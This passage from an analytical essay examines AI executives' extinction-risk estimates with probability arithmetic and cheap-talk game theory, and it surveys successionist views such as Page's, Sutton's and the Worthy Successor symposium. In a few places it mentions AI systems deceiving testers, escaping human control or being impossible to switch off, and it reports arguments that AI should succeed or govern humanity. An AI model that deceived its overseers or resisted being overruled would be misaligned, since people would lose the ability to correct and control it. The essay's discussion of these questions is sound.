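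Qualitative answers are even harder to interpret. "Non-zero" rules out only zero. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in twenty. It is also consistent with Altman's statement in October 2025 that he still considered superintelligence the greatest threat to mankind's existence, because the greatest threat can be unlikely if all the others are even less likely.

### Separating the arrival of advanced AI from its danger

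Two quite different questions contribute to a p(doom): whether anyone will build advanced AI in the period, and how likely doom is if they do. If doom requires advanced AI, the two answers multiply:

P(doom) = P(advanced AI) × P(doom given advanced AI)

The last term is a *conditional probability*, meaning the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true.

Legg has answered both questions, though nearly fourteen years apart. In June 2011, a person asked him how likely AI was to cause human extinction. He replied that extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years, and for the former he offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". In January 2025 he said that his old prediction of human-level AI by 2028 still seemed about right, which meant a 50% chance of AGI in the next three years. Both quotations appear in ControlAI's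 collection. Multiplying them gives:

- low estimate: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5%
- high estimate: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%

These would be Legg's probabilities that AGI arrives by about the start of 2028 and that extinction follows within a year. He did not multiply the numbers himself, and he may have changed his mind about the danger since 2011, so the result is an illustration, not his forecast.

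Separating the chance that advanced AI arrives by a given date from the chance that it then kills everyone shows where people disagree. Suppose two executives both think that advanced AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, but one puts the chance of its arrival by 2036 at 90% and the other at 10%. Their p(doom) figures for that date would be 18% and 2%. They disagree only about how soon the technology will arrive, which no safety experiment would settle, but a listener might conclude that the first executive distrusts it and the second trusts it.

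This also means p(doom) can rise without anyone becoming more pessimistic about AI itself. An executive who once gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving in time, and a 20% chance of causing doom if it did, would have had a p(doom) of 10%. Once the technology exists, the chance of arrival is 100% and p(doom) is 20%.

The formula fails if weaker AI can also cause the disaster. For instance, a group might use a model well short of human level to design a pathogen. A forecaster then has to add a second product, P(no advanced AI) × P(doom given no advanced AI). This extra term applies to Amodei's 2023 range because he included misuse.

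### From yearly risk to ten-year risk

Some forecasters state risk per year. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was an expert witness for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. At a pretrial hearing in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the existential risk from AGI at 1–3% a year over ten years, according to Local News Matters. The lawyer was trying to keep the figure from the jury, so Russell may have expressed it with more qualifications.

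To convert a yearly risk *h* into a ten-year risk, start with the chance of escaping disaster. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through all ten is (1 − *h*)^10, and the chance of disaster at some point is whatever remains:

ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^10

Russell's estimate of 1–3% a year amounts to roughly 10–26% over the decade. An annual risk of 1% gives 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and an annual risk of 3% gives 1 − 0.97^10, or 26.3%. Adding up ten years of 3% would give 30%, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the previous years.

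Assuming constant risk is convenient but probably wrong, since AI models are changing so quickly. If the risk were zero for five years and then 5% a year for the next five, the ten-year total would be 22.6%, close to the top of Russell's range. People deciding what to do now would still want to know that they had five safe years to prepare.

We can also use the same arithmetic to convert a total risk into an annual one, but the result depends on the time span. Amodei's 25% is equivalent to 2.8% a year if he meant ten years, but slightly under 1% a year if he meant thirty, which would put the risk for the first decade at about 9%. Musk's reply to Cruz is the only one in the table that gives both a number and a period in years, yet even it leaves a wide range, from about 1% a year (10% over ten years) to 4.4% a year (20% over five years).

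### What one company adds to the risk

A total risk, however well specified, doesn't show whether a company is making things better or worse. For that, a board member, regulator or prospective employee needs the difference between two conditional probabilities:

company's contribution = P(doom if the company continues) − P(doom if the company stops)

Two chief executives can give the same p(doom) even if their own estimates give one a strong reason to keep her company running and the other a strong reason to close his. Suppose both expect their companies to continue and put the chance of extinction at 20%. One believes that if her company closed, less careful rivals would hire its researchers and win its customers, raising the risk to 23%. By her estimate, the company's contribution to the risk is 20 − 23 = −3 percentage points. The other thinks that his company sets the pace for everyone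 else, and that the risk would fall to 12% if it stopped. By his estimate, his company's contribution is 20 − 12 = +8 points, which is equivalent to 640 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues, without giving numbers, that the chance of disaster depends on developers' choices. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He argues that a careful company can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. As evidence, he says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

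One company could plausibly improve others this way, but Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front both has more influence on its rivals and accelerates the whole field. To know whether Anthropic does more good than harm, outsiders would need an estimate of how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of the company, and he doesn't offer one.

A company's estimated effect on the risk also depends on what it is compared with. Amodei compares the world as it is with one in which Anthropic never existed, whereas a board deciding what to do next has to compare continuing with stopping now. Suppose the risk would have been 16% if a company had never been founded, is 20% if it continues, and would be 22% if it closed today and others took over its discoveries. Critics could correctly say that the company's existence has raised the risk by 4 percentage points, and its managers could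 correctly reply that closing it now would add another 2.

A third comparison is with the risk if every company stopped together. An executive might think that closing one company would leave the risk at 20%, while a worldwide halt would cut it to 2%. This executive could sincerely campaign for a halt and keep building in the meantime. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he has made a similar argument about speed. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if companies used it to improve alignment, though he did not say by how much.

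He has also said that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition does not test whether the company itself adds to the danger. A company might be right that safe AI is possible and still hurry everyone towards an unsafe version.

### How the estimates have moved

Amodei put the probability of catastrophe at 10–25% in 2023 and at 25% in 2025, but this is weak evidence that he grew more worried. He described the event differently each time, and Axios noted that he had given the 25% figure before. In between, he stopped giving numbers for a while. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said that people should measure risks as they come up, and that the last thing they wanted to do was slow down (Obsolete).

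In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, and by September he was urging the industry to slow its progress, citing AI's growing role in building AI and the swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident. He said he had not asked for this earlier because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them with the extra time. Outsiders can investigate these reasons, but he gave no new probability, so his estimate could have risen from 25% to 30% or to 60%.

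Musk's range of 10–20% has hardly moved since October 2024, and Cruz was still repeating it in September 2026 (TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026)). People can change their minds about a risk without changing the figure they state. If Musk had meant a 20% risk over the ten years to March 2035, and the yearly risk were constant, the remaining risk would have fallen to about 18% by July 2026, because sixteen months had passed without a catastrophe. If he always means the next ten years, the figure should stay at 20%. Both figures fall within his range. Musk has said he expects humans to lose control because it would be foolish to assume they could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, but he gives no reason in any of his answers in the table for choosing 20% rather than 5% or 60%. He also testified in his case against OpenAI that AI "could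 kill us all" (Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*), but this only means that catastrophe is possible, which is consistent with any of those numbers.

Altman has come to sound more hopeful. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and in an interview shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him that November, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Obsolete interprets this as Altman playing down the danger as OpenAI approached profitability. But he could have believed both statements all along, because the first described the worst outcome and the second described how likely he thought it was.

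His 2026 statements are harder to reconcile. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that, six weeks after calling the odds very low, he said no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop AI development. He also told Axios that AI models were developing faster than people could anticipate and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". That uncertainty leaves little basis for confidence that the danger is very low, and Altman has not explained why he is confident.

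The stated time frame for a catastrophe sometimes changes more than the stated probability. In June 2022, Christiano said that powerful AI systems had "a good chance" of irreversibly disempowering humanity, but gave no date. In September 2026, the month he joined OpenAI's board, he saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. "Meaningful" may be a smaller probability than "a good chance", but a government that had been planning for the 2040s would have to redo its plans.

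## What leaders say about AI replacing humanity

People's forecasts of catastrophe don't show whether they would accept AI replacing humanity. The evidence about what powerful people in technology want comes from an old argument between two billionaires, some essays and interviews, a closed symposium and recent company statements. Several of the best-known examples concern people who don't run a frontier AI company.

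### Larry Page and the "speciesist" remark

In 2015 Musk argued about AI with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk testified about the argument in April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that insane, and Page then called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The word, modelled on "racist", means someone who unfairly favours their own species.

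Musk had reasons to tell the story this way. He used it to explain why he helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, and he was suing the company for abandoning that purpose. He also runs a for-profit competitor, as he acknowledged on the stand. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the anecdote "oft-told", and stories can become more pointed with retelling. Musk had also fallen out with Page, who he said never spoke to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI.

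Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a separate account in his book *Life 3.0*. Landymore recounts it in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, where Page argues at Musk's birthday party that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes a longer extract in the essay *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), in which Page adds that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good".

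Tegmark's account supports Musk's claim that Page welcomed digital minds. But the passages quoted from it don't include the most shocking part of Musk's story, that Page thought human extinction would be fine. Someone could want digital minds to be free and also expect people to do well alongside them. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Musk himself testified that Page had predicted utopia. The evidence that Page welcomed powerful digital minds in 2015 is therefore fairly good, but the only source for the claim that he accepted the end of humanity is Musk, an estranged rival.

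### Richard Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton has defended succession openly and at length. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, and he has won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

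1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable. His argument assumes that humanity is not united, because a united humanity could decide not to build superintelligence. However, countries that disagree about almost everything else could still agree to ban one technology. His assumption that the most intelligent agents will gain power and resources is also open to doubt. The cleverest people do not generally run governments or own most of the land, although the gap between a person and a superintelligence could be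 far larger than any gap between people.

Sutton also gave reasons to welcome succession, since even a sound argument that it is inevitable would not make it good. He sees it as a major transition in the history of the universe, from living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to AI systems, which are designed and will be able to design others. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough to make him open to change. He said it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to dread.

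Patel objected that kinship is not enough. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, yet people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He wanted AI to have good values, just as parents want their children to have them. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on universal values, but said that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument that nobody can stop the change, because people could not then refuse it.

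Sutton's other remarks leave it unclear how much he would have humanity give up. He told the Wall Street Journal that if humans were truly "holding the universe back", he thought "it would be OK" for them to give way (reported by Landymore). In the abstract of a 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But when an investor asked him that year whether humans would become irrelevant if his work succeeded, he answered "I don't think that's true at all" and predicted a more interesting world for them (Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). He accepts the loss of human dominance more clearly than extinction, and these statements are consistent if he expects people to live interesting lives in a world they no longer run.

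Sutton, an academic, has also founded a start-up, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They hope to build an AI agent that runs on just 20 watts (BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Oak Lab is at an early stage and is not a frontier AI company, so Sutton's candour is weak evidence of what the heads of frontier companies want.

### The Worthy Successor symposium

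Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises gatherings for people who want to discuss AI succeeding humanity. He held one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to an extract from a press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He said in his invitation that the event was about "posthuman transition", not about AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

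Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a later symposium Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. It was by invitation only, and the reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

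The attendees also disagreed with one another. Some were *transhumanists*, who want to use technology to transform people, for instance by extending their lives or uploading their minds to computers. Others were *posthumanists*, who want humanity to produce descendants that leave it behind. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution. He expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company went further and said it would be acceptable if no humans survived. He thought the human spirit would live on in some sense because AI was trained on human writing.

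In his keynote, Faggella argued for asking "unpolite, uncouth" questions openly. He said consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch but might not be its best carrier. If AI could spread consciousness much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

Even someone who believes that consciousness is what matters could oppose letting machines replace humanity, because consciousness would end if the machines turned out to have no experiences. Vox's reporter rejects the premise itself, arguing that value is always value to someone and that people are valuable to themselves. But she agrees with Faggella that people have to discuss what they want their species to become, since brain implants and gene editing already make the question unavoidable. Public discussion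 also gives opponents a chance to reply, which they cannot do when successionists speak only among friends.

The naming rule probably made the conversation franker, but it made the claims harder to check. Vox concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view". The presence of company staff is weak evidence for this, because Carson and the reporter were there too and neither was a successionist. One unnamed researcher's opinion also doesn't establish his employer's position. Vox also points to wealthy supporters of *effective accelerationism*, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he doesn't mind whether intelligent life runs on cells or silicon. Vox lists Altman among the "tech heavyweights" who have joined the movement, because he once told Verdon on X that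 "you cannot outaccelerate me". That boast about speed does not show that Altman wants AI to replace anyone.

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, gave the Wall Street Journal a more modest estimate, saying that few people think humans should get out of the way, but that those who do hold positions of great influence. He is well placed to hear such talk, though he named nobody in the remarks Landymore quoted.

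### Altman and Musk on human control

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman argued that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-computer links would all arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He thought two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict, so a merger was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people might become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

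This is a warning about succession as much as an endorsement of merging, and Altman used "merge" very loosely. It could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and he believed that phones and social media had already begun the merge. In 2016 he had told the *New Yorker* about a more radical version, in which people upload their brains to the cloud, and said "I'd love that". Torres, who quotes the remark, adds that Altman signed up with a company called Nectome to have his own brain uploaded when he dies.

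Altman returned to the subject in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), writing that "the merge happens slowly" and predicting that many people would live much as they do now while some would choose to "plug in". In January 2026, OpenAI helped fund Merge Labs, a brain–computer interface start-up that Altman had co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the start-up's mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence to increase human ability and agency.

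Since then, Altman has repeatedly supported human control. In May 2026, he wrote on X that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that powerful AI must stay "subject to human control" and that people's long-term role would include deciding what is worth doing. In early November, Altman posted that people should always be in control of the future, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026).

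On 18 November, Altman discussed succession more directly, on stage with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly talk of a gradual handover to AI as something that will or should happen (Сизов (2026), in *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме*). EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he and Brockman agreed such a handover was a "terrible idea" but differed about the risks and safeguards. On 30 November, both men signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

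These statements are public, signed and recent, so they are much better evidence of Altman's declared position than a retold conversation is of Page's. They are also compatible with merging. Altman explained in a post on X that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). If brain implants made people far more capable, this rule would permit far more capable AI.

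Torres argues that merging would itself be replacement, because an uploaded mind has no body and would differ enough from a biological human to belong to a new species. That is a serious objection to calling the result human survival. But Torres also writes that, by Altman's own account, people "will be enslaved and then eliminated" in the best case. Altman proposed merging as a way to avoid conflict, and in 2025 he expected many people to choose to live much as before.

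Another critic, O’Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, calls Altman's position incoherent. Altman opposes a future in which people do only the tasks that AI decides to reward, and O’Shei replies that AI already influences which work gets rewarded. Software developers can refuse to use AI tools, for example, but O’Shei expects them to lose their jobs to colleagues who use them. This objection does not make Altman's goal incoherent, since people could still want to keep the power to change how the economy works, but it does show that humans can formally be in charge while having little choice.

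Musk also presents himself as humanity's defender. He testified that he cares about humans more than AI and wants a future like *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator*. Yet The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he compared AI to a very smart child who can be taught honesty and integrity but can't be controlled once grown up. He said the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, is "AI-human symbiosis". Musk therefore hopes that machines taught good values will treat people kindly, while Altman wants people to be able to overrule them, though both men can honestly say they want humanity to survive.

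### What "I want humanity to survive" can mean

In a 2025 interview, the journalist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel paused for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Asked again whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes", according to Complex. Many people took the pause as a confession, but Thiel may have been working out what "the human race" included, since Douthat had just been talking about successor species and mergers of mind and machine. The pause shows that he found the question difficult, but it is unclear which meaning of "the human race" he had in mind when he said "Yes".

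In the simplest sense, humanity survives if biological humans go on living. A thousand people on a reserve run by machines would meet that definition. Most people who say they want humanity to survive presumably want more, such as a large population, decent lives and some say in what happens.

A stronger meaning is that humans keep control, perhaps by approving every important decision or by letting AI govern while keeping the power to dismiss it. That power could gradually become a formality if nobody understood the AI's decisions well enough to object.

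The speaker may instead care about consent, and accept any change that people choose. But if people with implants take all the good jobs, someone who refuses one has a choice only in the sense that O'Shei's developers do. Future generations also can't consent to a handover that their ancestors made.

Some speakers count uploaded or merged descendants as part of "humanity." If every biological human died out and a billion uploaded minds remained, they could call that survival, while Torres would call it extinction. The unnamed researcher at the symposium extended the idea further, to machines that had only learned from human writing. Company charters that promise to benefit humanity are ambiguous in the same way.

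Finally, the sentence might express a limit on risk. Wanting humanity to survive is compatible with gambling on it. Let *G* be the value of what AI would bring if all went well, and *L* the value of what extinction would destroy, both measured against a world without advanced AI. Someone who simply weighs expected gains against expected losses would accept a probability of extinction *p* whenever

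(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1% if extinction would destroy 99 times as much value as AI could add, and 20% if it would destroy only four times as much. Someone who thinks no gain could justify a 1% risk rejects this kind of weighing. Altman has said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, but he calls the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low", not zero, and continues to build AI. Unless he thinks OpenAI adds nothing to the danger, he must accept some risk, and he has not said how much.

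### Five questions that would separate the answers

Imagine two chief executives who both say, sincerely, "I want humanity to survive." The first wants ordinary people to go on running the world. The second hopes that most people will upload their minds and leave government to AI. They could answer five more precise questions like this:

| Question | First executive | Second executive |
|---|---|---|
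| If the last biological human died peacefully in 2200 and advanced AI carried on, would that be a catastrophe? | Yes | No, provided that uploaded people were among the survivors |
| Should people always be able to overrule and shut down the most capable AI, even if it governs better than they do? | Yes | No, if people had voted to let it govern |
| If most people merged with AI, should those who refused keep an equal say in how the world is run? | Yes | No, but they should have a safe place to live |
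| If a computer ran a copy of your mind after your body died, would a human being have survived? | No | Yes |
| What is the highest chance of human extinction you would accept in return for a cure for every disease? | One in a million | One in twenty |

The first and fourth questions are best asked together. The second executive does not mind the end of biological humans because he considers uploaded people human. A successionist who thought uploads were not human, and would welcome AI with no human descendants, would answer "No" to both questions. A listener who asked only the first question could easily confuse this successionist with the executive.

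Their answers also give the two executives reasons to act differently now. The first has a reason to fund reliable ways to shut AI down and to oppose laws that let it own property or hold office. The second has a reason to invest in brain scanning and to give AI more authority as it improves. A board that heard only the shared sentence would not know which of these plans it was approving.

### Why a preference is harder to check than a forecast

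A leader who forecasts extinction will usually have made other forecasts that can be checked sooner. If a leader expects AI to escape human control within ten years because it is learning to deceive its testers, outsiders can look for that deception next year. They can also compare the leader's earlier predictions about AI with what happened. Wanting humans to stay in charge is a preference rather than a prediction, so the release of a new model can't prove it right or wrong.

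Leaders' actions are some evidence of what they want, but also depend on what they believe. OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs would make sense as a way to keep people capable enough to control AI, to help them evolve into something else, or to make money from brain implants. Nobody has yet had a real chance to hand the world over to AI, the choice that would best distinguish people who want a successor to humanity from people who don't.

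People can also change their preferences or discover that they never had a settled one. Altman may no longer favor merging with AI as he did in 2017, or he may see it as the way to keep control. Outsiders can't tell from his recent statements, but he could clarify by answering the questions above.

Successionists also have a reason to hide their views. The researcher at the symposium was cheerful about the end of humanity in sympathetic company and with a promise of anonymity, but he might have answered differently under his own name. An anonymous survey could reduce the pressure to hide such views. A public pro-human statement is weaker evidence of a leader's views if a successionist would readily make it too. Precise answers are at least easier to compare with later decisions. For example, a leader who has said that people must always be able to shut AI down would have to explain approving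 a system that nobody could switch off.

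## When talk that costs nothing is informative

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Most of what AI leaders say about extinction and human survival fits that description. Cheap talk can still be informative if listeners know what the speaker stands to gain from it.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, whose employer has a demanding job and an easy one but doesn't know how able she is. Suppose the easy job would bore her if she is able, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if she isn't. She then has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it even if she isn't able, she will always claim to be able, and the employer learns nothing by asking. This is called *pooling*, where people who differ in what they know or want all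 make the same statement.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

Sally either wants exactly what her employer wants or wants the same job whatever the truth, but in most real conversations the speaker's and listener's interests overlap only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In this model, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

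Suppose the sender is an AI leader and the receiver a regulator. Let *θ* be the leader's honest estimate of the chance of catastrophe, from 0 to 1, and let *a* be how strictly the regulator acts, on the same scale. The regulator wants *a* to equal *θ*, while the leader wants it to equal *θ* + *b*. If the gap *b* is 0.1, a leader who puts the risk at 20% wants the regulator to act as if it were 30%. In the standard version, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the action it wants:

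regulator's loss = (*θ* − *a*)²

leader's loss = (*θ* + *b* − *a*)²

The regulator knows *b* and starts out thinking that every value of *θ* is equally likely.

Exact reports don't work here. If the regulator took them at face value, a leader who believed the risk was 20% would report 30%. The regulator would learn to subtract ten points, so the leader would add ten more, and so on. But if the regulator distinguishes only between "low" and "high", a leader can exaggerate only by saying "high" instead of "low", which may overstate the risk by more than the leader wants.

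Call the boundary between the two messages *t*. On hearing "low", the regulator knows only that *θ* is between 0 and *t*, and chooses the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing "high", the regulator chooses (1 + *t*)/2. A leader whose estimate is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the messages, so that leader's preferred action must lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*.

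If *b* is 0.1, the boundary between "low" and "high" is 0.30. The regulator acts at 0.15 after "low" and at 0.65 after "high". A leader who believes the risk is 0.30 wants the regulator to act at 0.40, which is equally far from both. A leader who believes the risk is 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15. This leader therefore truthfully says "low", despite wanting a stricter regulator.

With more messages, each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it, so the scale soon runs out of room. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the exact limit. The leader can send *N* distinguishable messages only if

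2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

For *b* = 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.4 with two messages and 1.2 with three, so at most two messages will work. For *b* = 0.3, it is 1.2 with two messages, so the regulator learns nothing and acts at 0.5 whatever the leader says. This happens whenever *b* is a quarter or more.

Talk can convey nothing even when *b* is zero, an outcome called a *babbling equilibrium*. If listeners ignore everything a speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and listeners then have no reason to start paying attention. Farrell and Rabin think this prediction is absurd for people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. It is less absurd for a public that has decided all AI executives are salesmen and would therefore ignore even an honest warning.

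### What the model implies for exact percentages

A leader's statements could distinguish a hundred levels of risk, as whole percentages seem to, only if *b* were below 1 in 19,800. The leader and the regulator would have to agree on the right response to within about 0.005 of a percentage point. Even ten levels require agreement to within 0.56 of a point. When a leader says "20%", a listener who knows that their interests differ should hear something closer to "high".

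How much a message conveys also depends on the direction of the speaker's bias. In the example with *b* = 0.1, "low" narrows the estimate to between 0 and 30%, while "high" leaves everything from 30% to 100%. If the leader instead wanted the regulator to act as if the risk were ten points lower, the boundary would be at 70% and "high" would be the more precise message. Altman's description of the odds as "very low" would therefore be more informative if he stood to gain from alarm rather than calm.

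A rough message can still be useful. With *b* = 0.1, a message of just "low" or "high" cuts the regulator's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 to 0.031. Wolitzky notes that in this version of the model the sender also does better on average when more information reaches the regulator. Leaders whose words nobody trusts therefore have a reason to look for ways to prove what they believe that require some sacrifice.

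The exact thresholds depend on assumptions that don't hold for AI. Few regulators consider a 95% risk and a 5% risk equally likely, and none knows *b*. Farrell and Rabin also observe that people lie less than game theory predicts. The general result that closer interests allow more precise communication doesn't depend on these details.

### What leaders gain from alarm and from calm

The gap between what a leader wants and what listeners want depends on who is listening. With each of the main audiences, leaders have reasons to exaggerate the danger and reasons to play it down.

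| Audience | Reason to sound alarmed | Reason to sound calm |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to make a fortune | A pause or a disaster could destroy their investment |
| Regulators | Strict rules may burden smaller competitors more | Strict rules may stop the company's own work |
| Recruits | Researchers worried about safety want an employer who shares the worry | Others will not build something that might kill their families |
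| Rivals | Frightened rivals may slow down | Rivals may conclude that powerful AI is close, and speed up |
| Courts | A plaintiff can stress the danger of what a defendant is doing | A defendant's warnings may show that it knew of the danger |

Leaders probably have the most reason to be honest with recruits. Someone who joins under a false impression can find out within months, resign and say so publicly, as Coxon did after four months at Anthropic. Investors can sell their shares if they feel misled, but they rarely see inside the company. Testimony in court isn't cheap talk in the strict sense, because the law punishes some false statements.

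The model also assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker is biased. A regulator who wrongly thinks a leader gains from alarm will discount a warning that the leader has already toned down. Much of the argument about AI leaders' sincerity is about which way they are biased.

### The charge that doom talk is marketing

Critics on the left have made the charge most forcefully. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026) argues more mildly in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction can also advertise the technology's power. Marx (2026) adds in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories generate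 press coverage, and that the companies' effect on the environment is a greater threat than rogue AI.

Ioan Marc Jones uses the term *criti-hype* for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeat round numbers like 10% and 20% and seldom ask for evidence. He also lists technology executives' failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years. Gates's failed promise of good news is a reason to distrust executives' forecasts in general, but it isn't evidence that their warnings are advertising.

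A warning can help sell AI, as these critics say, but the leaders who issue warnings may still believe them. Sally might truthfully say she is able even though the claim also gets her a better salary. Only a large enough incentive to exaggerate makes talk worthless. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a regulator facing a leader with a bias of 0.1 still learns something from a claim of 90%, but should treat it as merely "high".

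David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" that concerns about AI risk were a corporate publicity stunt, because the concerns are decades old and he had been in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In his testimony, published by openparliament.ca, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. He thought they were mostly frightened of what they were a few years from building, and wanted something to defuse the race but didn't believe anything could.

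The people behind If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for a halt, say they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI and told them that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to build ever larger models. So these leaders heard the case for extinction risk from people who opposed their projects, though a company can still profit from a sincere, long-held worry.

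Defenders also argue that inviting the government to shut you down would be strange marketing, and some members of Congress responded to the September 2026 warnings by proposing a pause. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled when the public takes them at their word. Alarm doesn't reliably win over officials either. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon had rejected Coxon's warning within two days of his resignation.

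The suspicion that leaders want favourable regulation, which Sacks voiced in September, is harder to dismiss. A company might welcome licences that only large firms can afford and still fight anything stricter. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety rules on developers of the largest models. An executive who wanted only convenient rules would have opposed the bill, but so would one who feared AI and thought the bill badly written. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know which strict rules each company would accept, including rules that would make it lose its lead.

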